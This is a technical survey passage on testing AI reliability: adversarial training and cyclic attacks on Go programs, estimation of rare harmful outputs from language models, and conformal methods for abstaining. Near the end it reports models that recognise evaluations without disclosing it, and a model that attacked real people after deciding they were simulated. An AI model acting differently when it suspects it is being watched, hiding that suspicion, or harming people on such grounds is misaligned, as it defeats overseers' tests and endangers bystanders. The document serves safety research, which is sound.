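When an adversary stops finding failures, the developer can't tell whether none are left or the adversary isn't good enough to find the rest. Adversarial training may therefore produce a system that never fails catastrophically without giving the developer a strong argument that the system is that reliable.

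In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used adversarial training on a classifier meant to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier let through, and the researchers retrained it on what they found. The time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a special search tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary text was unchanged. The classifier had become about twice as hard to fool, but it was still well short of the reliability that Christiano's argument requires.

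### Go programs and their trained opponents

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine the winner, so a search for failures needs no human judge. The best programs are far stronger than any person, which makes Go a good test of whether high average ability is enough to prevent bad failures.

Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

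The adversary won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play. Yet it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then capturing the whole ring before KataGo defends it. People can copy this "cyclic attack". Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, used it to beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the research team's website.

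KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The retrained versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these versions and tested two other defences. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training for a KataGo network. The second was a new program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

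| Program | Training against the attack | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Prepared positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research version of KataGo | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
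| Transformer-based program | None | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages also depend on how much training each adversary had, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that KataGo got worse. The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

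Defending against an attack that doesn't change took comparatively little compute, and after nine rounds the research version beat every earlier adversary almost every time. Most of the successful new attacks used rings again, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside. A person who understands the trick can deal with all of these, but the networks seem to have learned particular examples of it. One adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but won less often against deeper searches.

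Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks, since Go has clear rules and few legal moves. The results give some reason to doubt that higher average ability alone will remove such failures. But the attackers could practise against a copy that never changed, and a system that adapts to its opponents would be harder to exploit. The failures are also benign in Christiano's sense, because KataGo plays badly in these positions and does not pursue some other goal, so they are only indirect evidence about whether adversarial training could eliminate malign failures.

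There is little later evidence from Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. Shin had said before the match that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, and he planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. The match is therefore better evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength than about the cyclic attack. A month later Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can still beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the remark but describes no test of a current version.

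Any such test would need adversaries trained against the current version. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows why, using other kinds of trained agents. It tested six defences against 432 adversaries, all trained by the same method but with different settings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of adversaries against one defence overlapped little with those that worked best against another. A developer who reuses the attacks that broke the last system may therefore conclude that a new one is robust when it has only become vulnerable to different attacks.

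## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search such as MetaEase looks for the worst input, however unlikely that input is. It doesn't estimate how often the procedure will fail in use, which matters a great deal for a system with many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

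### The rule of three

Suppose a procedure fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that every trial passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the limits for the spam filter in section 1 and for the puzzle networks in section 3, where 10,000 clean trials would still allow a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion clean trials, or 95 years at one trial per second.

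If some trials fail, the typical relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures. Ten failures in 10,000 trials are compatible with any rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. A typical error of 10% requires about 100 failures.

### Importance sampling

Direct testing is slow because nearly every trial passes. *Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use and Q(x) its probability in the test, and let F(x) be 1 if the procedure fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

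failure rate = average of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x), over inputs drawn from Q.

An input that is ten times as common in the test as in use counts for a tenth as much, which cancels out its higher frequency. The formula works only if Q gives nonzero probability to every failure that can occur in use.

For example, suppose a delivery robot fails only when all five of its sensors are dirty, and each sensor is dirty on 10% of days, independently of the others. The failure rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000 days. A tester simulates days on which each sensor is dirty half the time, so all five are dirty on 1 day in 32. Such a day is (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032 times as likely in reality as in the simulation, so the tester counts it as 0.00032 of a failure. If 1,000 simulated days include 31 failures, the estimate is 31 × 0.00032/1,000, or 0.99 failures per 100,000 days. The typical error of such a test is about 18%,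 and direct testing would need about 3.2 million days to be as accurate.

If the robot also failed on 1 day in 10,000 because of a map error unrelated to its sensors, the true rate would be about 11 in 100,000. About nine in ten tests of 1,000 simulated days would include no map error, and the tester would still report about 1 in 100,000, with no sign that anything was missing. The formula is correct on average only because the remaining tests would overestimate the rate, by a mean factor of about ten.

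### Splitting

*Splitting* reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. It needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer, and a series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where reaching the last level means failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability of failure as a product:

P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_K, given L_K₋₁)

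Suppose a river floods when it rises five metres, and one storm in ten raises it by a metre, one in ten of those raises it by a second metre, and so on. A tester simulates 1,000 storms, and about 100 reach the first metre. The tester makes ten copies of each at that moment and continues them with different random weather, which gives about 1,000 storms for the second round. After five rounds, the tester multiplies the fractions of storms that succeeded in each round, all about one tenth, and estimates the chance of a flood at about 1 in 100,000 per storm. Simulating 5,000 storms from start to finish would most likely have produced no flood at all.

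Splitting works only if the score reflects progress towards a failure. If the flood came from a dam that breaks without warning, the copied storms would be no closer to a flood than the others.

### Rare answers from language models

A language model that samples its answers at random may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models and used another model to judge the answers. With the randomness switched off, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

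Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. This comparison is a weak check for the rarest failures. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the direct samples contain one failure on average, and the comparison excluded requests whose direct samples contained none.

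The wording of a request can change the estimate far more than sampling error does. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording.

They therefore also tried to predict the risk from untested requests. If a share s of requests has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that n new requests include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is 95% for s = 1% and n = 300. They estimated s from 30% of the reworded requests, and the predictions for the other 70% were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every "new" request was another version of one they had already tested. Real users may ask for quite different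 things.

Liu and colleagues applied splitting to partly written answers. Their method pauses the model at fixed points, sorts the drafts into groups, and continues about the same number of drafts from each group. It adjusts the drafts' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if ten drafts together carry 1% of the weight, the method might replace them with 100 copies that carry 0.01% each. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail. This estimate is correct on average however the drafts are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it imprecise.

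Liu and colleagues tested the new method on a small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to detect toxic ones. About a million direct samples from one story opening included 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each run of the new method generated 14,336 stories. The best grouping used the model's internal activations for early drafts and the classifier's score for later ones, and was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Using the classifier's score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random groups were worse. The spread of the results implies that Angell and colleagues' method was about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling here. This is far from the savings Angell and colleagues found in their own tests, but Liu and colleagues used a different model and task.

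Even with the best grouping, estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain, because 13 failures are compatible with rates from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem of the robot's map error in a further experiment. They set up each method to look for stories that were toxic by a strict definition, then used the same samples to estimate how many were toxic by a looser one. Direct sampling gave a rate of 2.9 in 10,000 under the looser definition. Splitting came within a few per cent of this with most groupings, but Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 in 10,000 because it had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition.

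Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) studied how often a similar model writes text that is too difficult for children. They measured difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the change by a rule that favours difficult text. They then reweight the results to correct for the bias this rule introduces. They compared this method with 4.2 million direct samples, using the same amount of generated text for each.

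Some levels of difficulty never appeared in the direct samples, so those samples give only an upper limit of about 7 in 10 million on how often each occurs. The biased sampling gave estimates for these levels, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimated value. But doubling the run length changed some of the estimates for the rarest levels by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust those only to the right order of magnitude.

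### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

These methods can only be compared fairly on cases where the true probability is known. Wu and Hilton (2024) built such a benchmark at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, and described it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They called the task *low probability estimation*.

The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight random sources of text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. Output randomness was switched off, so each input always led to the same next piece of text. Each model was run on 4.3 billion inputs from each source, and outputs were chosen that occurred with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs.

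Squared error is a poor way to score the results. If the true probability is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 3 in a million, so the method that reports "never" would win. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate e:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss is zero for an exact estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers.

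By this measure, importance sampling did best, a method that works with the model's activations came second, and both beat direct sampling. The activation method splits the activations from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This gives the right probability only if the two parts are independent.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the answers needed to fit the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu therefore scored the methods again in 2026 with a loss that needs no adjustment, the integral from p to e of

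(t − p)/(t + s)ᵅ dt.

The small positive number s keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. They also rescaled the losses so that a tenfold error counts about equally for all true probabilities. With α = 1.5, tenfold overestimates and underestimates receive about the same penalty. Their splitting method, which also works with activations, then came first on two of the three models and tied with the pairing method on the third. With α = 2, which penalises underestimates more, the pairing method beat splitting because pairing tends to overestimate.

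Overestimating the failure rate is usually less dangerous than underestimating it when the estimate is used to decide whether a system is safe to release. But a method that overestimates on one benchmark may underestimate elsewhere, so its estimates are not upper limits.

### Estimates that don't run the network

Importance sampling has to find failures to estimate how often they occur. Wu and Hilton give an example where finding them is impractical but estimating their probability is easy. The function SHA-256 scrambles any input into 256 binary digits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a particular output, but the outputs look like random digits, so each one should have a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

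ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies similar reasoning to AI systems. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 of its features are extreme at once, and each is extreme 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if they always become extreme together, the probability is 1%.

ARC's general approach passes a probability distribution through the network instead of a single input. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, estimates the distribution of the first layer's outputs, uses that estimate as the input to the next layer, and continues through the last layer. Unlike the ranges from interval propagation in section 4, these distributions are only approximations.

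The simplest version treats each layer's values as Gaussian (following a bell curve) and tracks only their means and how they vary together. This can be very inaccurate for rare events. If x follows a standard bell curve, ReLU(x) has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation gives a probability of about 4 in a million that ReLU(x) exceeds 3, but the true probability is 1,350 in a million.

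The approximation is much better in wide networks with random weights, where each unit adds up many small and nearly independent contributions. *Cumulant propagation*, which ARC introduced in 2022, also tracks the remaining differences from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. Tracking more orders improves accuracy, but the computation required grows quickly. For a layer of 256 units, the full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries, and the fourth-order table has about 4.3 billion.

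Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, gave a method that is faster than sampling for networks with random, untrained weights, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. To estimate the average output with a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of units per layer. Their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor proportional to n. They proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε is no larger than about 1/n. The theorem bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, so it does not bound the error for a particular network.

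ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and the results agreed with the theory. The algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, but often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

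The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For example, if N is a million, that probability is 1 in 100 million, and a million direct samples would have a 99% chance of containing no such event.

### Trained networks

These results depend on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and a method for trained networks would need to know which ones to track. ARC hopes to provide this information as "advice" that is updated at every training step, but in May 2026 it expected this to be much harder than the work on random networks.

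The hope rests on a conjecture that ARC calls the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any computing budget, some method that reasons from a network's structure is at least as accurate as random sampling, provided it is given suitable advice. Accuracy equal to sampling's would not be enough to measure very rare failures, but ARC expects such a method to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

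ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of very small trained networks on which researchers can test such methods. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

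For the smallest network, ARC derived the error rate almost exactly. When the two input numbers are close together, the network in effect multiplies each by a factor and compares the results. The factors differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a thin wedge of inputs, about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach similar accuracy.

ARC worked out approximately what five of the 16 hidden units in the 432-parameter network compute, but most of the others have too many strong connections to analyse in the same way. ARC would regard an estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. The Llama model that Angell and colleagues tested has almost 20 million times as many parameters.

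### When the test differs from real use

Like the spam filter's limit in section 1, all these estimates assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a procedure fails on one in ten inputs of a certain kind and on no others. If that kind makes up a millionth of the test inputs but a thousandth of the inputs in use, the measured failure rate is 1 in 10 million, while the real rate is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who sends only inputs of that kind can raise the real rate to 1 in 10.

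A tester can allow for a limited shift in the input distribution. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to include any input that might occur. But k could then be enormous, and the tester would need to show that the failure rate in the test is far below what direct sampling can measure.

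The estimates also assume that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Models may also leave such suspicions undisclosed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

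A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would in use, but suppose it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 clean trials, only the other 400 provide evidence about its behaviour in use. If those 400 trials resemble ordinary use, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the failure rate in use, instead of 0.03%. If the model suspects a test in every trial, the trials give no limit. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it can only reweight failures that occur during the test. An estimate computed from the model's weights might solve it, because it wouldn't depend on how the model acts in any trial, but nobody can yet produce one for a model of this size.

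Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

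## Abstaining when confidence is low

A procedure that fails on 20% of inputs can still be useful if it recognises many of those inputs and declines to answer them. The usual method, *selective prediction*, assigns a confidence score to each of a predictor's answers and abstains when the score is below a threshold. Two numbers describe the result: coverage, which is the share of inputs the procedure answers, and the error rate among those answers.

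*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of abstaining to a 1970 paper by Chow, which weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining to answer. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining, answering is better only when the chance of being wrong is below 10%. Applying this rule requires knowing that chance, but a trained network outputs only a score.

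A procedure that never answers makes no errors, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much a system can answer if its answers must always be right. In formal mathematics, some collections of yes-or-no questions have definite answers, but any program that always responds, with either an answer or an abstention, must abstain or be wrong on at least one of them. The methods below accept a small error rate instead.

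### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. It gets 380 of the 400 easier questions right (95%) and 420 of the 600 harder ones (70%). The table compares three confidence scores for the same answers.

| Score | Confidence on easier questions | Confidence on harder questions | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 95% | 70% | Yes | 0.69 |
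| C | 99% | 90% | No | 0.69 |

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Score A is calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, as in the example in section 1, so any threshold keeps either all the answers or none. With score B, a threshold of 90% keeps the 400 easier questions and cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. Score C's numbers are too high, but a threshold of 95% works equally well because thresholding depends only on the order of the scores. However, 30% of the answers to which C assigns 90% confidence are wrong, so a user who took that figure at face value would be misled.

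Language models often resemble score C. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on question answering, classification and extracting data from text. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% on the easiest dataset to 80% on the hardest. A rule such as "answer only when at least 95% confident" therefore doesn't guarantee any particular error rate by itself. A developer has to measure the error rate at each threshold on questions with known answers.

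### Choosing the threshold from labelled data

Take a model that again gets 800 of 1,000 labelled questions right, but whose score takes many values. The developer wants an error rate of at most 5% and considers six thresholds:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers | (Wrong + 1)/1,001 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.3% | 0.04 |
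| 0.85 | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2.1% | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 3.1% | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 49 | 7% | 4.995% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20.1% | 1.00 |

The loosest threshold that passes is 0.80, where the observed rate is exactly 5%, but the true rate there could easily be 6%. Picking the loosest passing threshold favours those whose observed rates were low by chance on this sample. Two methods correct for this, and they give different guarantees.

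The first comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It applies to any loss L(λ) that never exceeds some number B and never rises as the threshold λ rises. Given n labelled inputs, the method picks the lowest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

By the theorem, the expected loss on the next input is then at most α, as long as the labelled inputs and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition.

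For abstention, the loss is 1 when the procedure answers incorrectly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. The formula then gives the fifth column of the table, and with α = 5% the method picks 0.70.

To prove this, suppose we also knew the right answer to the next question, and chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of all 1,001 questions received a wrong answer. The next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of receiving a wrong answer would be at most 5%. We don't know the right answer, so the formula adds 1 to the count, as if the model had got that question wrong. This can only make the threshold stricter, which never adds wrong answers, so the 5% limit still holds.

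The guarantee applies to the error rate over all questions, including the declined ones. At the threshold of 0.70, about 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, which amounts to 7% of the questions answered.

A guarantee on the error rate among answers requires the second method, from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each threshold, it computes the p-value in the last column, which is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the true error rate among answers were 5%. The method starts at the strictest threshold, moves down the list, and stops at the first p-value above a chosen limit δ. With δ = 0.10, the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the developer uses 0.90 and the system answers 400 questions.

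The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled data, the true error rate among answers is at most α. Because of the stopping rule, the method can accept a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if it accepts the strictest such threshold, which happens with probability at most δ. The theorem requires the labelled data to be drawn independently from the same source as the future inputs.

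The same data thus lead to 700 answers under one guarantee and 400 under the other. The guarantees also differ in how they account for an unlucky labelled sample. Learn then Test limits the chance of a bad threshold to δ, while the guarantee of conformal risk control is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. In an experiment on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues used conformal risk control to keep the share of diseased pixels that a network misses to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, and many individual splits exceeded 10%.

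### Extending conformal methods to the error rate among answers

The conformal formula doesn't apply directly to the error rate among answers, because raising the threshold can increase that rate. If the procedure declines one more question that it would have answered correctly, a larger share of its remaining answers are wrong. Several papers from 2026 deal with this problem.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the promise still holds with an extra error term,

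2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when someone removes one labelled example, and E[K] is its average. A score that ranks errors well keeps K small, so discrimination improves the guarantee itself as well as the coverage. If α is 5%, n is 1,000 and K averages 5, the term is about 0.95 percentage points. As Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out, an excess of this kind has to be divided by the coverage to give the excess error rate among answers. At 40% coverage it would be about 2.4 points. Angelopoulos states the bound for selective prediction without this division, which the proof requires.

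Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which an earlier method exceeds its permitted error rate. That method took the loosest threshold that met its condition on the labelled data. Wang and colleagues' method instead starts from a threshold with a proven safety margin and loosens it only as far as the margin allows, which is very little when the margin is small.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) allows losses that vary by degree, such as the squared error in predicting how long a patient will stay in hospital. The procedure uses labelled data to compute a non-negative number E for each new case, constructed so that the average of L × E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It uses the prediction only if E is at least 1/α. The loss is then at most α × L × E, so the average loss over all cases is at most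 α. A second version limits the average loss per prediction used in a batch of cases. Bai and Jin recommend the first version when overall harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the second when only low-risk predictions should be used.

None of these theorems assumes anything about how the network works or how good its score is. A bad score makes the procedure abstain more often but can't break the guarantee, just as a bad network in focal search (section 3) slows the search but can't make the path worse than the bound allows.

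In good conditions, error rates can come close to the target. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, set a limit of 15% wrong answers for two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On conversational questions, the models answered 46.2% of the questions and 14.3% of those answers were wrong. On medical multiple-choice questions, they answered 58.7% and 13.8% of those answers were wrong. A more cautious method based on a confidence bound answered 6 to 7 percentage points fewer questions. However, Lin and Dong's guarantee is weaker because it holds only in the limit as the labelled sample grows.

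### An average is not a promise for each input

All these guarantees are averages over inputs. Suppose a procedure makes 7 errors on 360 routine questions and 13 errors on 40 unusual ones. Its overall error rate is the promised 5%, but a user who asks only unusual questions gets a wrong answer about a third of the time.

The average error rate also changes with the mix of questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a single threshold on school science questions to keep the error rate within 10%. After a moderate change in the proportions of easy and hard questions, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

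The remedy is to choose a separate threshold for each group of questions and divide δ by the number of groups, so that all the guarantees hold at once. This requires defining the groups in advance and having enough labelled examples for each. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the observed error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, but coverage also fell, from 84.9% to 47.8%. With a Llama model, coverage fell by 22 percentage points.

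Even when the mix of questions stayed the same, the single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials with Qwen3-4B, more than the 5% that δ allowed. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small labelled sample, but their procedure is another likely cause. It takes the loosest of 100 thresholds that passes, instead of stopping at the first failure, so the proof of Learn then Test does not cover it. Chance variation in the test questions probably also contributed.

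Larger changes break exchangeability altogether. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 broke their promise. (The next section covers ways to notice such a change.)

### How much must a procedure decline?

A simple calculation shows whether a target is realistic. Let μ be the error rate when the procedure answers everything, α the permitted rate among answers, and c the coverage. The inputs on which the predictor is wrong include at most a share α of the answered ones and, at worst, all of the declined ones. So

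μ ≤ αc + (1 − c),

and rearranging gives

share declined = 1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With μ = 20% and α = 5%, the procedure must decline at least 0.15/0.95 of its inputs, or about 16%. No confidence score or amount of labelled data can lower this minimum. The procedure reaches it only if the predictor would have got every declined input wrong. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would decline 158 of the 200 that the predictor gets wrong and answer the other 842, with 42 errors. The conformal risk control guarantee has a slightly lower minimum, μ − α or 15%, because it counts errors as a share of all inputs.

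Real procedures decline many more questions than the minimum. In the worked example, Learn then Test declined 600, of which the minimum accounts for 158. Another 242 come from the imperfect ranking, since even the threshold with an observed error rate of exactly 5% declines 400. The last 200 come from requiring 90% confidence with only 1,000 labelled examples. A better score would reduce the 242 and more labels would reduce the 200, but only a more accurate predictor can reduce the 158.

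Kotte used the minimum share of questions a model must decline to explain why thresholds often cannot meet strict targets. If at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, models that averaged a 44% error rate on a set of trivia questions must decline at least 38% of them. On a harder set, where the error rate was 80%, they must decline at least 78%. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target, and even the best statistical method could certify a threshold for only 80. The minimum is lower for more accurate models. In identifying names in news articles, it fell from 35.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 15.6% for one with 72 billion.

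If a procedure with error rate μ when it answers every input declines a share a of its inputs, and a share d of those would have been wrong, the error rate among its remaining answers is (μ − a × d)/(1 − a). This assumes that abstaining leaves the answers themselves unchanged, but training a model to abstain may change them. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adds a third factor, the net share of answers that training corrects. On trivia questions at 72.7% coverage, a good confidence threshold picked which questions to decline about as well as a model trained to abstain. The trained model still had a lower error rate because it answered more questions correctly.

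### When a model is confidently wrong

*Semantic entropy* is a popular confidence score for language models. The model answers the same question several times, a second step groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. When Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions, a large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score. If 10% of the answers in such a group are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate below 10% without declining every question.

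Phillips and colleagues therefore added a second signal, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it processes the question and predicts whether the answer will be right. The classifier gave different scores to many answers that had zero entropy. On the trivia questions, the classifier had a higher AUROC than entropy for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.88).

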